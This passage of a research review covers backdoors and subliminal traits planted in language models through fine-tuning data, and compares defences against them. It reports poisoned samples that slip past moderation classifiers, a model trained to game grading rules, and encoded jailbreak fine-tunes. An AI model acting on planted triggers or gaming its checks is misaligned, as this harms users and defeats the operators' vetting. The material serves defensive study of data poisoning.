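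For the backdoor to work, at least some of the clean samples had to resemble the poisoned ones. In a version with 10,000 poisoned lists, 33.6% of answers were in German after adding 20,000 clean lists, but none were after adding 20,000 general instructions instead. Replacing only half of the clean lists with general instructions lowered the rate to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

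These results go further than those of Souly and colleagues, who found that clean data made little difference to a backdoor. They also show that, under the removal definition, the sum of individual effects can be far from the total effect. Removing either the poisoned lists or the clean ones from the large mixture lowers the rate of German answers from 72% to zero. Each group therefore has an effect of 72 percentage points, and the two effects sum to 144, twice the real total. With the harmful examples of Qi and colleagues, the individual effects summed to far less than their combined effect.

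### Bird names, cheating and handwritten digits

Homeopathic learning can happen without a teacher that has a hidden trait. Clarke and colleagues used 600 samples in which Michael asked for a bird and the answer was an outdated American bird name from an 1838 book. In the clean samples, James or Alice asked, and the answers were names from the same book that are still in use. All the answers were genuine bird names, so nothing in them would have failed either check.

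After training on the poisoned samples alone, Qwen3-8B answered 8.1% of general questions from Michael as if it were living in the 19th century. Adding 20,000 clean samples raised this to 71.9%, and Gemma 3 4B reached 77.3%. The rates for other names stayed low. A language model graded these answers and counted too many as 19th-century. When people checked 220 answers it had counted this way in related Gemma runs, the main rater agreed with only 55.5%. The true rates are probably well below 70%, but grading errors alone can't account for so large an increase.

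In a third experiment, on misaligned behaviour, the poisoned samples showed the assistant gaming the grading rules of small tasks. Each sample included an inoculation prompt, a system message that openly asks for the bad behaviour during training. Developers use these prompts hoping that the model will link the behaviour to the request and behave well when the request is absent. The clean samples were the original model's honest answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary system message.

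| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 4.3% |
| Only poisoned samples | 6.7% |
| 20% poisoned, 80% honest answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| 20% poisoned, 80% general instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| 20% poisoned, 80% school mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.0% |

Under the ordinary system message, only 4.5% of the answers from the model in the third row were misaligned. Every training set had 970 samples and every run took the same number of steps, so neither dataset size nor training length can explain the difference. The effect is much smaller than with German or bird names, and the figures for trained models are each run's highest rate, so they somewhat overstate misalignment at a typical point in training. A layered defence would also have a better chance of catching this data, because the cheating is visible in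 the text and a schema that requires one fixed system message would reject the inoculation prompt, although the name Michael in an ordinary user message would pass.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern even in a small image classifier. They added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The trained classifier mistook 9.8% of other digits with the patch for a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so again the clean data strengthened the effect only when it resembled the poisoned data.

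### Why clean data can help the poison

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. Two features could account for the trait in their model. One is the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the other is the trigger, such as the name Michael. Let t be the part of the trait that the student attributes to the task and g the part it attributes to the trigger. If the poisoned samples show the full trait, with a value of 1, and the clean ones show none, the student chooses t and g to minimise

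$$n_p(1-t-g)^2+n_c\,t^2+a\,t^2+c\,g^2$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and this version assumes the clean task is identical to the poisoned one. The terms with a and c penalise moving away from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because a whole task is a much stronger feature of a sample than a single name and so needs a smaller change in the weights.

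With 10 poisoned samples, no clean data, a = 1 and c = 10, the penalty is 1 for attributing the whole trait to the task (t = 1, g = 0) and 10 for attributing it all to the trigger. The best compromise is t = 0.83 and g = 0.08. The student has learned something like "answer in a German way when continuing lists". The trait hardly appears in conversation because a request for a short story, for example, is not a list of numbers.

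With 99 clean samples added, the student would be wrong on all 99 if it still attributed the trait to the task, so the penalty on that explanation is now 100. The penalty on the trigger is still 10, because the clean samples don't contain it. The best compromise becomes t = 0.05 and g = 0.48, and a chat message that mentions Michael now produces almost half of the trait.

The general formula for the share of the trait that the trigger brings out in conversation is

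$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where q measures how closely the clean samples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The table keeps a = 1 and c = 10.

| Poisoned samples | Clean samples | Match q | Share of the trait L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | – | 8% |
| 10 | 99 | 1 | 48% |
| 10 | 99 | 0 | 8% |
| 2 | 99 | 1 | 16% |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 72% |
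| 100 | 0 | – | 9% |

The formula reproduces the main findings. Clean data of the same kind strengthens the backdoor, but unrelated data does not. With very few poisoned samples, no amount of clean data is enough, because L can never exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p). For a file of fixed size, L peaks when the file contains a mixture of poisoned samples and clean data of the same kind.

With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% when 100,000 clean ones are added. These figures are close to the observed 0% and 72%, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants to illustrate curves they had already measured, so the match is not a successful prediction. Measurements of internal activity in two students are better evidence. In the student trained only on poisoned lists, the activity moved slightly towards German whatever the name. In the student trained on the mixture,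 it moved strongly towards German for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

The regression also wrongly predicts that no number of poisoned lists can install a backdoor without clean data. Gemma 3 4B learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. The regression also omits batch size. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor never appeared in runs with batches of 64 samples or fewer, but it appeared in some runs with larger batches. Clarke and colleagues therefore treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

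Apart from the image classifier, the experiments cover only two small open-weight models and use poisoned data that the researchers constructed. Nearly all of the fine-tuning used LoRA. The effect is also not universal, since the risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned without any clean data. Nobody has yet shown homeopathic learning in a large commercial model or found a case that arose by accident.

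### Judging a file in isolation

Even so, the results undermine a common way of approving data. A company might test 5,000 samples from a new contractor by training a copy of its model on them alone and looking for bad behaviour. With the German number lists, the company would have found none, even if it had known the trigger, because the backdoor would have appeared only after it added the samples to its own 100,000 clean records. Merging two approved files can therefore be dangerous even when one of them contains no poison.

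A trigger can also arise by accident. Contractors often have their own templates, greetings or signatures, which mark their samples just as "Michael" marked the poisoned lists. If one contractor drafts its answers with a model that has an unwanted trait, the company's other records could supply the contrast that teaches the new model to link the trait to that contractor's marker. Clarke and colleagues describe a similar risk for laboratories that train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. The finished model might show the trait only in the subject that the faulty model covered, so a general test would miss it.

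Dilution is also a poor response to a suspicious batch. It lowered the misalignment from unmarked financial advice, hid it when the advice had a special system message, and created a backdoor from the number lists. An operator who cannot tell which case applies is safer leaving the batch out.

An approved dataset can become unsafe when the training settings change. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a student trained on the same 25,800 number lists named the cat 3% of the time under full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with a rank-1 adapter. A service that approves a file and then lets the customer choose the training settings has not assessed the resulting model.

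## Checks that look beyond the single sample

Besides checking each record's text, an operator can examine who supplied the record, how it compares with the rest of the file, how training on it would change the model's weights, and how the tuned model behaves. Some defences also modify training to reduce the influence of bad samples. Most of the evidence comes from a few models, and several of these methods fail on the same data as the classifier.

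### Where the samples came from

A provenance check compares the record of a sample's origin with the operator's rules. The record can list the account that submitted the sample, the case it concerns and any model that drafted the answer. The operator can then reject samples of unknown origin, limit how many each source contributes, and count the classifier's flags by source.

Counting flags by source can reveal an attack that is not apparent from the file's total. Suppose the classifier has a false positive rate of 1%, and one contractor supplied 200 of 10,000 samples. If those 200 are harmless, about two of them should be flagged. Twelve flags would occur by chance only about once in a million. In the whole file, where about 100 flags are expected, the ten extra would hardly stand out. The calculation assumes that the contractor handles ordinary cases. One who deals with threats and abuse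 could easily produce twelve false positives.

Cheruvu and colleagues list five routes by which toxic conversations enter training data: shared datasets in public repositories, text scraped from forums, untrusted suppliers, a chatbot's own conversations with users, and careless collection. A provenance record helps most with suppliers and user accounts, because the operator can remove everything from a bad source. It helps less with public datasets, where the publisher may have planted the poison, and with forum text, which often comes with only a username.

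Subliminal learning works best between models with the same base, so the record for each model-written answer should also name the base of the model that wrote it. An operator tuning a Qwen model could then treat answers from other Qwen derivatives as riskier than answers from an unrelated model. Neither the schema check nor the classifier can make this distinction from the text.

The case for provenance checks rests more on reasoning than on experiments. The checks miss poisoned data from a source the operator trusts, and they offer little protection against a customer who writes the whole fine-tuning file.

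### How the samples compare with each other

An anomaly detector learns what typical text in a dataset looks like and scores each sample by how much it differs. It doesn't need a list of harms, so it could in principle find poison that no moderation policy describes. But it only works if the poisoned samples look unusual.

The test in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* suggests that anomaly detectors often miss poisoned samples that resemble the benign data. The poisoned samples, about 2% of the data, were meant to make the tuned model reveal other contributors' questions, and they looked like the benign mathematics samples around them. Three detectors each examined the questions alone, the answers alone and the two together, with a threshold meant to flag the strangest 2% of samples. The best result came from a detector called CVDD, which caught 39% of the poisoned samples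 when it examined only the answers, and 37% of its flags were correct. The same detector caught only 14% when it examined questions and answers together, and none when it examined only the questions. An operator would not know in advance which of the three inputs to use.

A language model that judged each sample for relevance, safety and privacy did even worse. It caught 4% of the poisoned samples, and only 1.7% of its flags were correct, slightly below the rate expected from random selection. Such a judge is in effect another moderation classifier, so it has the same difficulty with samples that are individually acceptable.

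Checking for one specific pattern, such as a link between a phrase and answers in German, can work better, but the operator has to think to compare languages. The number lists in subliminal learning have no visible feature for such a check to count.

### How a sample would move the model

A gradient-based filter estimates the effect of a sample on the model before training. Let ℓ(z) be the training loss on sample z and H a measure of harm that varies smoothly with the weights. A small training step of size ε on z changes the weights by −ε∇ℓ(z), so the harm changes by approximately

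$$\Delta H\approx-\varepsilon\,\nabla H\cdot\nabla \ell(z)$$

A filter can compare the gradient of a sample's training loss with the gradient of a measure of harm. If the two point in opposite directions, a training step on the sample increases the harm. The filter can rank every sample by this estimated increase and remove the worst. Influence functions estimate a sample's effect on the fully trained model instead of the effect of a single step. Either method can give a low risk score to an offensive sample that makes the model safer, such as a threat followed by a refusal, which a moderation classifier might delete.

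The results so far are modest. In the test by Paulo and colleagues, removing the samples that influence functions rated most influential reduced misalignment only slightly. In *DataShield*'s test, one model was still far less safe after tuning on the filtered data than before tuning. Together, the remaining samples can still teach the behaviour.

These filters also depend on the choice of H. A measure based on harmful requests can miss wrong drug doses and backdoors. An estimate made before files are merged cannot account for clean data added later, as in homeopathic learning.

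### Finding a trait that nobody has named

An operator can learn more from weight changes by comparing whole datasets. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called STIFLE for a teacher model that may have an unknown trait. The teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and the operator tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each. The update from each run is the difference between the tuned and original weights.

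The method assumes that the trait changes the weights in much the same way every time, while useful skills vary from task to task. It estimates the trait's direction as

$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

where Δ̄ is the average update and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how the updates vary around that average. If the directions vary independently, the formula scores each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose three updates move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill's. The average movement is six times larger for the skill, but the mean divided by the variance is 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill. The estimate therefore points almost entirely along the trait.

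Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with teachers instructed to prefer particular animals. The ten tasks included lists of numbers, colours and minerals, as well as mathematics and news summaries. They estimated the trait's direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the update for the tenth. Subtracting the right amount removed the animal preference without hurting performance on the task. When they changed the weights much further along the same line, the model began to mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An operator could discover the trait this way without suspecting it beforehand.

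The method needs several varied datasets from one teacher and a separate training run for each, so it suits a laboratory that uses its own models as teachers better than a service that receives one file. It also returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, so a person has to interpret the direction. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in one model with rank-8 LoRA, and left conditional traits such as backdoors for later work.

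### Replacing bad answers instead of deleting them

Cheruvu and colleagues built the defence Optimus after finding that filtering was not enough. Optimus keeps the prompt of each flagged sample and replaces the answer with either a stock apology or a considerate reply that a safety-trained model writes for that conversation. After fine-tuning on the repaired data, the operator runs direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the safe answer more likely and the flagged answer less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model.

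In their tests with Llama-2-Chat and replies that were bad only in context, deleting the samples flagged by OpenAI's classifier left the rate of toxic replies at 53.0%. Replacing the answers in those samples with tailored replies lowered the rate to 19.5%, and then applying DPO lowered it to 9.7%, below the 13.1% of a chatbot trained without poison. In a similar test, DPO was much less effective without the replacement answers in the fine-tuning data.

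Optimus can tolerate some classifier failures but not others. Cheruvu and colleagues reduced their classifier's recall to 15% for one kind of poison at a time. The rate of toxic replies stayed close to 13.1% when the classifier missed biased opinions or answers that overlooked a risk, but it was 46% when the classifier missed agreement with toxic messages, the most common kind of poison. If the classifier flags nothing, as with German answers or number lists, Optimus has no answers to replace.

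StarDSS, a rival method, uses a guardrail model to score partial answers during training and reduces learning from the unsafe parts. In the test by Cheruvu and colleagues, the guardrail model scored many of the toxic passages badly, and the chatbot still gave toxic replies 54.3% of the time. One run also failed to converge.

### Training less on suspicious tokens

A classifier may miss a harmful passage inside an otherwise useful sample, and deleting the whole sample would waste the useful part. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this by comparing each token's probability under two reference models, the original safe model and a copy they made unsafe by tuning it on toxic data. A token that is much more likely under the unsafe copy is probably part of a harmful answer.

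Let π_θ, π_p and π_n be the probabilities that the model in training, the safe model and the unsafe copy give to a token. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_t\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_p}-\eta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_n}\right)\right)$$

$$\eta=1-4\min\!\big(\sigma(\log\pi_p-\log\pi_n),\ 0.5\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β sets the strength of the constraint. With the very small β that An and colleagues use, 0.001, the formula is nearly the same as ordinary fine-tuning with each token's gradient multiplied by

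$$w\approx\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{2\pi_p}{\pi_p+\pi_n}\right)$$

If both reference models give a token a probability of 0.3, its weight is 1 and the model learns from it normally. If the safe model gives it 0.01 and the unsafe copy gives it 0.49, the weight is 0.04.

An and colleagues trained three open-weight models on samples that combined an ordinary task with material from one of two harmful datasets, PureBad or BeaverTails. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the dual-reference loss.

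| Model | Mathematics with PureBad | Mathematics with BeaverTails | Chat summaries with PureBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.2 → 1.3 | 37.7 → 2.9 | 77.2 → 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.2 → 33.3 | 54.5 → 26.5 | 83.3 → 40.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.5 → 42.0 | 59.7 → 19.0 | 90.0 → 75.4 |

The dual-reference loss reduced the harm every time, but only two of the nine models came close to safe. Performance on the ordinary task ranged from 1.1 points better to 4.1 points worse. In a backdoor version of the test, between 20% and 49% of requests containing the trigger still succeeded. The loss also helped with unpoisoned data. After tuning on chat summaries alone, Llama-2 complied with 22.1% of harmful requests, compared with 2.1% when the loss was used. The gains for Qwen and Gemma were smaller.

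An and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can fail on kinds of harm absent from the unsafe copy's training data. A wrong drug dose would probably receive nearly full weight, because there is no particular reason for either reference model to assign it a higher probability than the other.

### Penalties for moving away from the original model

The operator can also penalise the tuned model for departing from the original, without identifying the bad samples. Constrained fine-tuning, an earlier method that An and colleagues used for comparison, applies most of its penalty to the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal normally begins. When whole samples were harmful, it cut the success rate of PureBad attacks from about 90% to 10–25%. It did much worse when the harmful passage came later in the answer.

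Liminal training, the method proposed in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalises changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, most heavily at the start of training:

$$\mathcal L(\theta;t)=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda(t)\sum_k D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0,k}\,\|\,p_{\theta,k}\big)$$

Here θ₀ is the original weights, and the sum is over the answer tokens. The divergence D_KL is zero when both models give the same probabilities and grows quickly as the probabilities differ more. If the original model gives "yes" and "no" 50% each, moving to 55% and 45% gives a divergence of only 0.005, but moving to 90% and 10% gives 0.51. The weight λ stays constant for the first pass through the data and then declines to zero.

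Across five models, fine-tuning on number lists from animal-loving teacher models raised the average probability of naming the animal by 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 points with it. When the training data was worked mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the increase from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the models kept most of their improvement in mathematics (22.2 points instead of 23.0). The loss in mathematics varied between models, and Llama-3-8B improved by 7.3 points less with the penalty. The animal-naming probabilities are averages over the whole training run, so they could understate a trait that appears late.

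Timing mattered in a test with a more visible trait. A small Qwen model trained on mathematics solutions written in French then answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time. With liminal training, the rate stayed at the original model's 5.5%, but a penalty applied only in the last third of training left it at 39.1%. Timing may explain part of the conflict with Feng and colleagues' findings, although their penalties acted on the weights instead of the token probabilities.

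Rewording the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers were less reliable remedies, and stopping training early did not prevent the transfer. Egan and colleagues point out that some other remedies, such as removing a known steering vector, require the operator to know the trait. Liminal training does not require this knowledge, so it is more practical for an ordinary file. Its effect on misalignment is unknown because the researchers could not reliably produce subliminal misalignment in their models.

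### An agent that audits the tuned model

Providers' standard tests use the same questions for every tuned model, so they can miss behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger or encoding. The training data often contains clues to that trigger or encoding. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an agent that looks for such clues and then tests them on the model, described in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*.

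The agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with access to the dataset and to the model before and after tuning. It could read individual samples, request summaries of the whole dataset, question both models, run Python code and give the tuned model a test of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt that test, for example by adding a suspected trigger to every request. It ended each audit by giving the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, with reasons.

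Egler and colleagues tested this approach on eight harmful and five benign fine-tunes of OpenAI models. The harmful ones covered hidden jailbreaks (ways around a model's refusals), encoded content, a small amount of poisoned data in a mostly benign file, emergent misalignment, a backdoor and subliminal learning. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets. It flagged some harmless samples in the mostly benign file but none of the poisoned ones.

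For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which makes 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones. The table gives the percentage of audits of harmful models that scored above the threshold, at three false positive rates.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Questions to the models only | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
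| Reading samples only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Reading and questions | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Reading, questions and standard test | 1.9 | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Reading, questions and adapted test | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Reading, questions and summaries | 41.9 | 43.7 | 51.1 |
| Reading, questions, adapted test and summaries | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| All of the previous row, plus Python | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

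The full set of tools detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 23.1% for reading samples alone. Questioning the models without seeing the data was almost useless. The combination worked because the agent could, for example, find an encoding in the samples and then use it to ask the tuned model a harmful question. The original model gave a confused response to the encoded question, while the tuned model gave a harmful answer.

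The 1% false-alarm rate is fragile because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 benign audits. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that false alarm cut the full set's detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%. Even if all 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. But the audits were 20 repeats on each of five benign models, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent audits would about how the agent would treat other customers. The smaller set with the adapted test looks more dependable, with 45.3% detection and no false alarms, but Egler and colleagues compared all these sets on the same 13 models.

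Some false alarms were understandable. A model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. Egler and colleagues labelled fine-tunes by their purpose, so a benign dataset that weakened refusals counted as a false positive. An operator who cares more about a fine-tune's effect than its purpose might still want that warning. The agent also gave high scores to a protein dataset because it mistook the contents for false medical information.

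Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect. When the agent did flag it, it was often because the agent mistakenly found the wording of the prompts suspicious. Poison hidden in a mostly benign file was also hard to find until the agent could request summaries of every part of the dataset. With the full set of tools, the agent detected all eight attacks at least once.

In another version of the audit, ten agents that could only read samples and question the models each audited the job, and an eleventh reviewed their reports and investigated further. This setup detected 49.4% of harmful fine-tunes with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. Current models are much more capable than Claude Sonnet 4 and might find more attacks. However, Egler and colleagues warn that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak even a benign model, so better auditors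 could also raise more false alarms.

### Watching the model in use

A provider can keep checking a model after release by examining its internal activity as it processes a request. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested this on models tuned to answer harmful requests in encoded form. The researchers trained a linear probe on the activity of several tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, some harmful and some benign, and applied it to requests in both familiar and new encodings.

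The probe correctly classified 96.8% to 100% of the encoded harmful requests, depending on the encoding, and at least 99.6% of requests to the benign models. OpenAI's moderation tool caught almost none of the harmful requests because it judged only the visible text. A capable language model told to watch for encoded messages caught nearly all of them in most encodings, but only 45.8% in one. Training the probe on plain text alone was not enough, but adding one family of encodings improved it greatly.

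These results cover only encoded requests, and nobody in the study tried to design an attack against the probe. The probe would probably miss a trigger that makes a model answer in German, since neither the request nor the answer is harmful. A probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, so a company that uses someone else's hosted model cannot install one.

### Cost, delay and false alarms

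The basic audit, which had access to samples and both models, took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs that Egler and colleagues ran cost $120 on average. The version with eleven agents would cost at least ten times as much as the basic audit, which is still affordable for a $120 job but not for one that costs a few cents.

False alarms may be a bigger problem than the expense of the audits. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious. At the rates for the full set of tools, the agent would catch five or six of the malicious jobs and wrongly flag about 100 honest ones. Blocking every flagged job would block about 18 honest jobs for each malicious one. Human review of flagged jobs is more reasonable, and the reviewer can start from the agent's written evidence.

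| Addition | Cost or delay | False alarms or side effects | Gap it can cover | Example it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Record-keeping from the start | Suspicion of sources with unusual work | Planted samples with ordinary text | A trusted source that is compromised |
| Anomaly detector | One extra scan of the file | Unusual but honest samples | Odd text outside any harm category | Poison that resembles the task |
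| Gradient or influence filter | About one training pass, often more | Useful samples with high scores | Harmless-looking text with a harmful effect | A backdoor whose trigger the test lacks |
| STIFLE | One training run per dataset | A direction that may not be a trait | An unknown subliminal trait | Possibly, a trait tied to a trigger |
| Optimus | About twice the training time | Replaced answers in honest samples | Samples similar to those the classifier flags | A file with no flags |
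| Dual-reference loss | An unsafe copy and two sets of probabilities | Slightly weaker task performance | Harm inside a useful sample | A kind of harm the unsafe copy never learned |
| Liminal training | An extra calculation at each step | Less learning in some models | A subliminal preference | Misalignment, so far untested |
| Auditing agent | Minutes and about $1 or more | Benign tuning that weakens refusals | Triggers and encodings | Most subliminal traits |
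| Probe in use | A small calculation per request | Few in the one test | Encoded requests | A harmless-looking backdoor |

Some of these additions partly duplicate the classifier. Optimus starts from the classifier's flags, and the dual-reference loss relies on an unsafe copy of the model trained on familiar kinds of harm. Both can limit the damage from samples that a filter misses, but they are weakest where the harm is unlike anything in their training data. A standard test of harmful requests also repeats what providers already do.

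Provenance and the auditing agent add more new information. Provenance can connect samples whose text reveals nothing, and the agent can use the data to decide how to test the model. Neither depends on a list of harm categories, and the agent examines the model produced by the customer's actual training settings. Subliminal traits remain the largest gap for both. The operator's best option there is to avoid training on answers from a model with the same base. If that isn't possible, the next best is to try liminal training and compare the result with an ordinary run.
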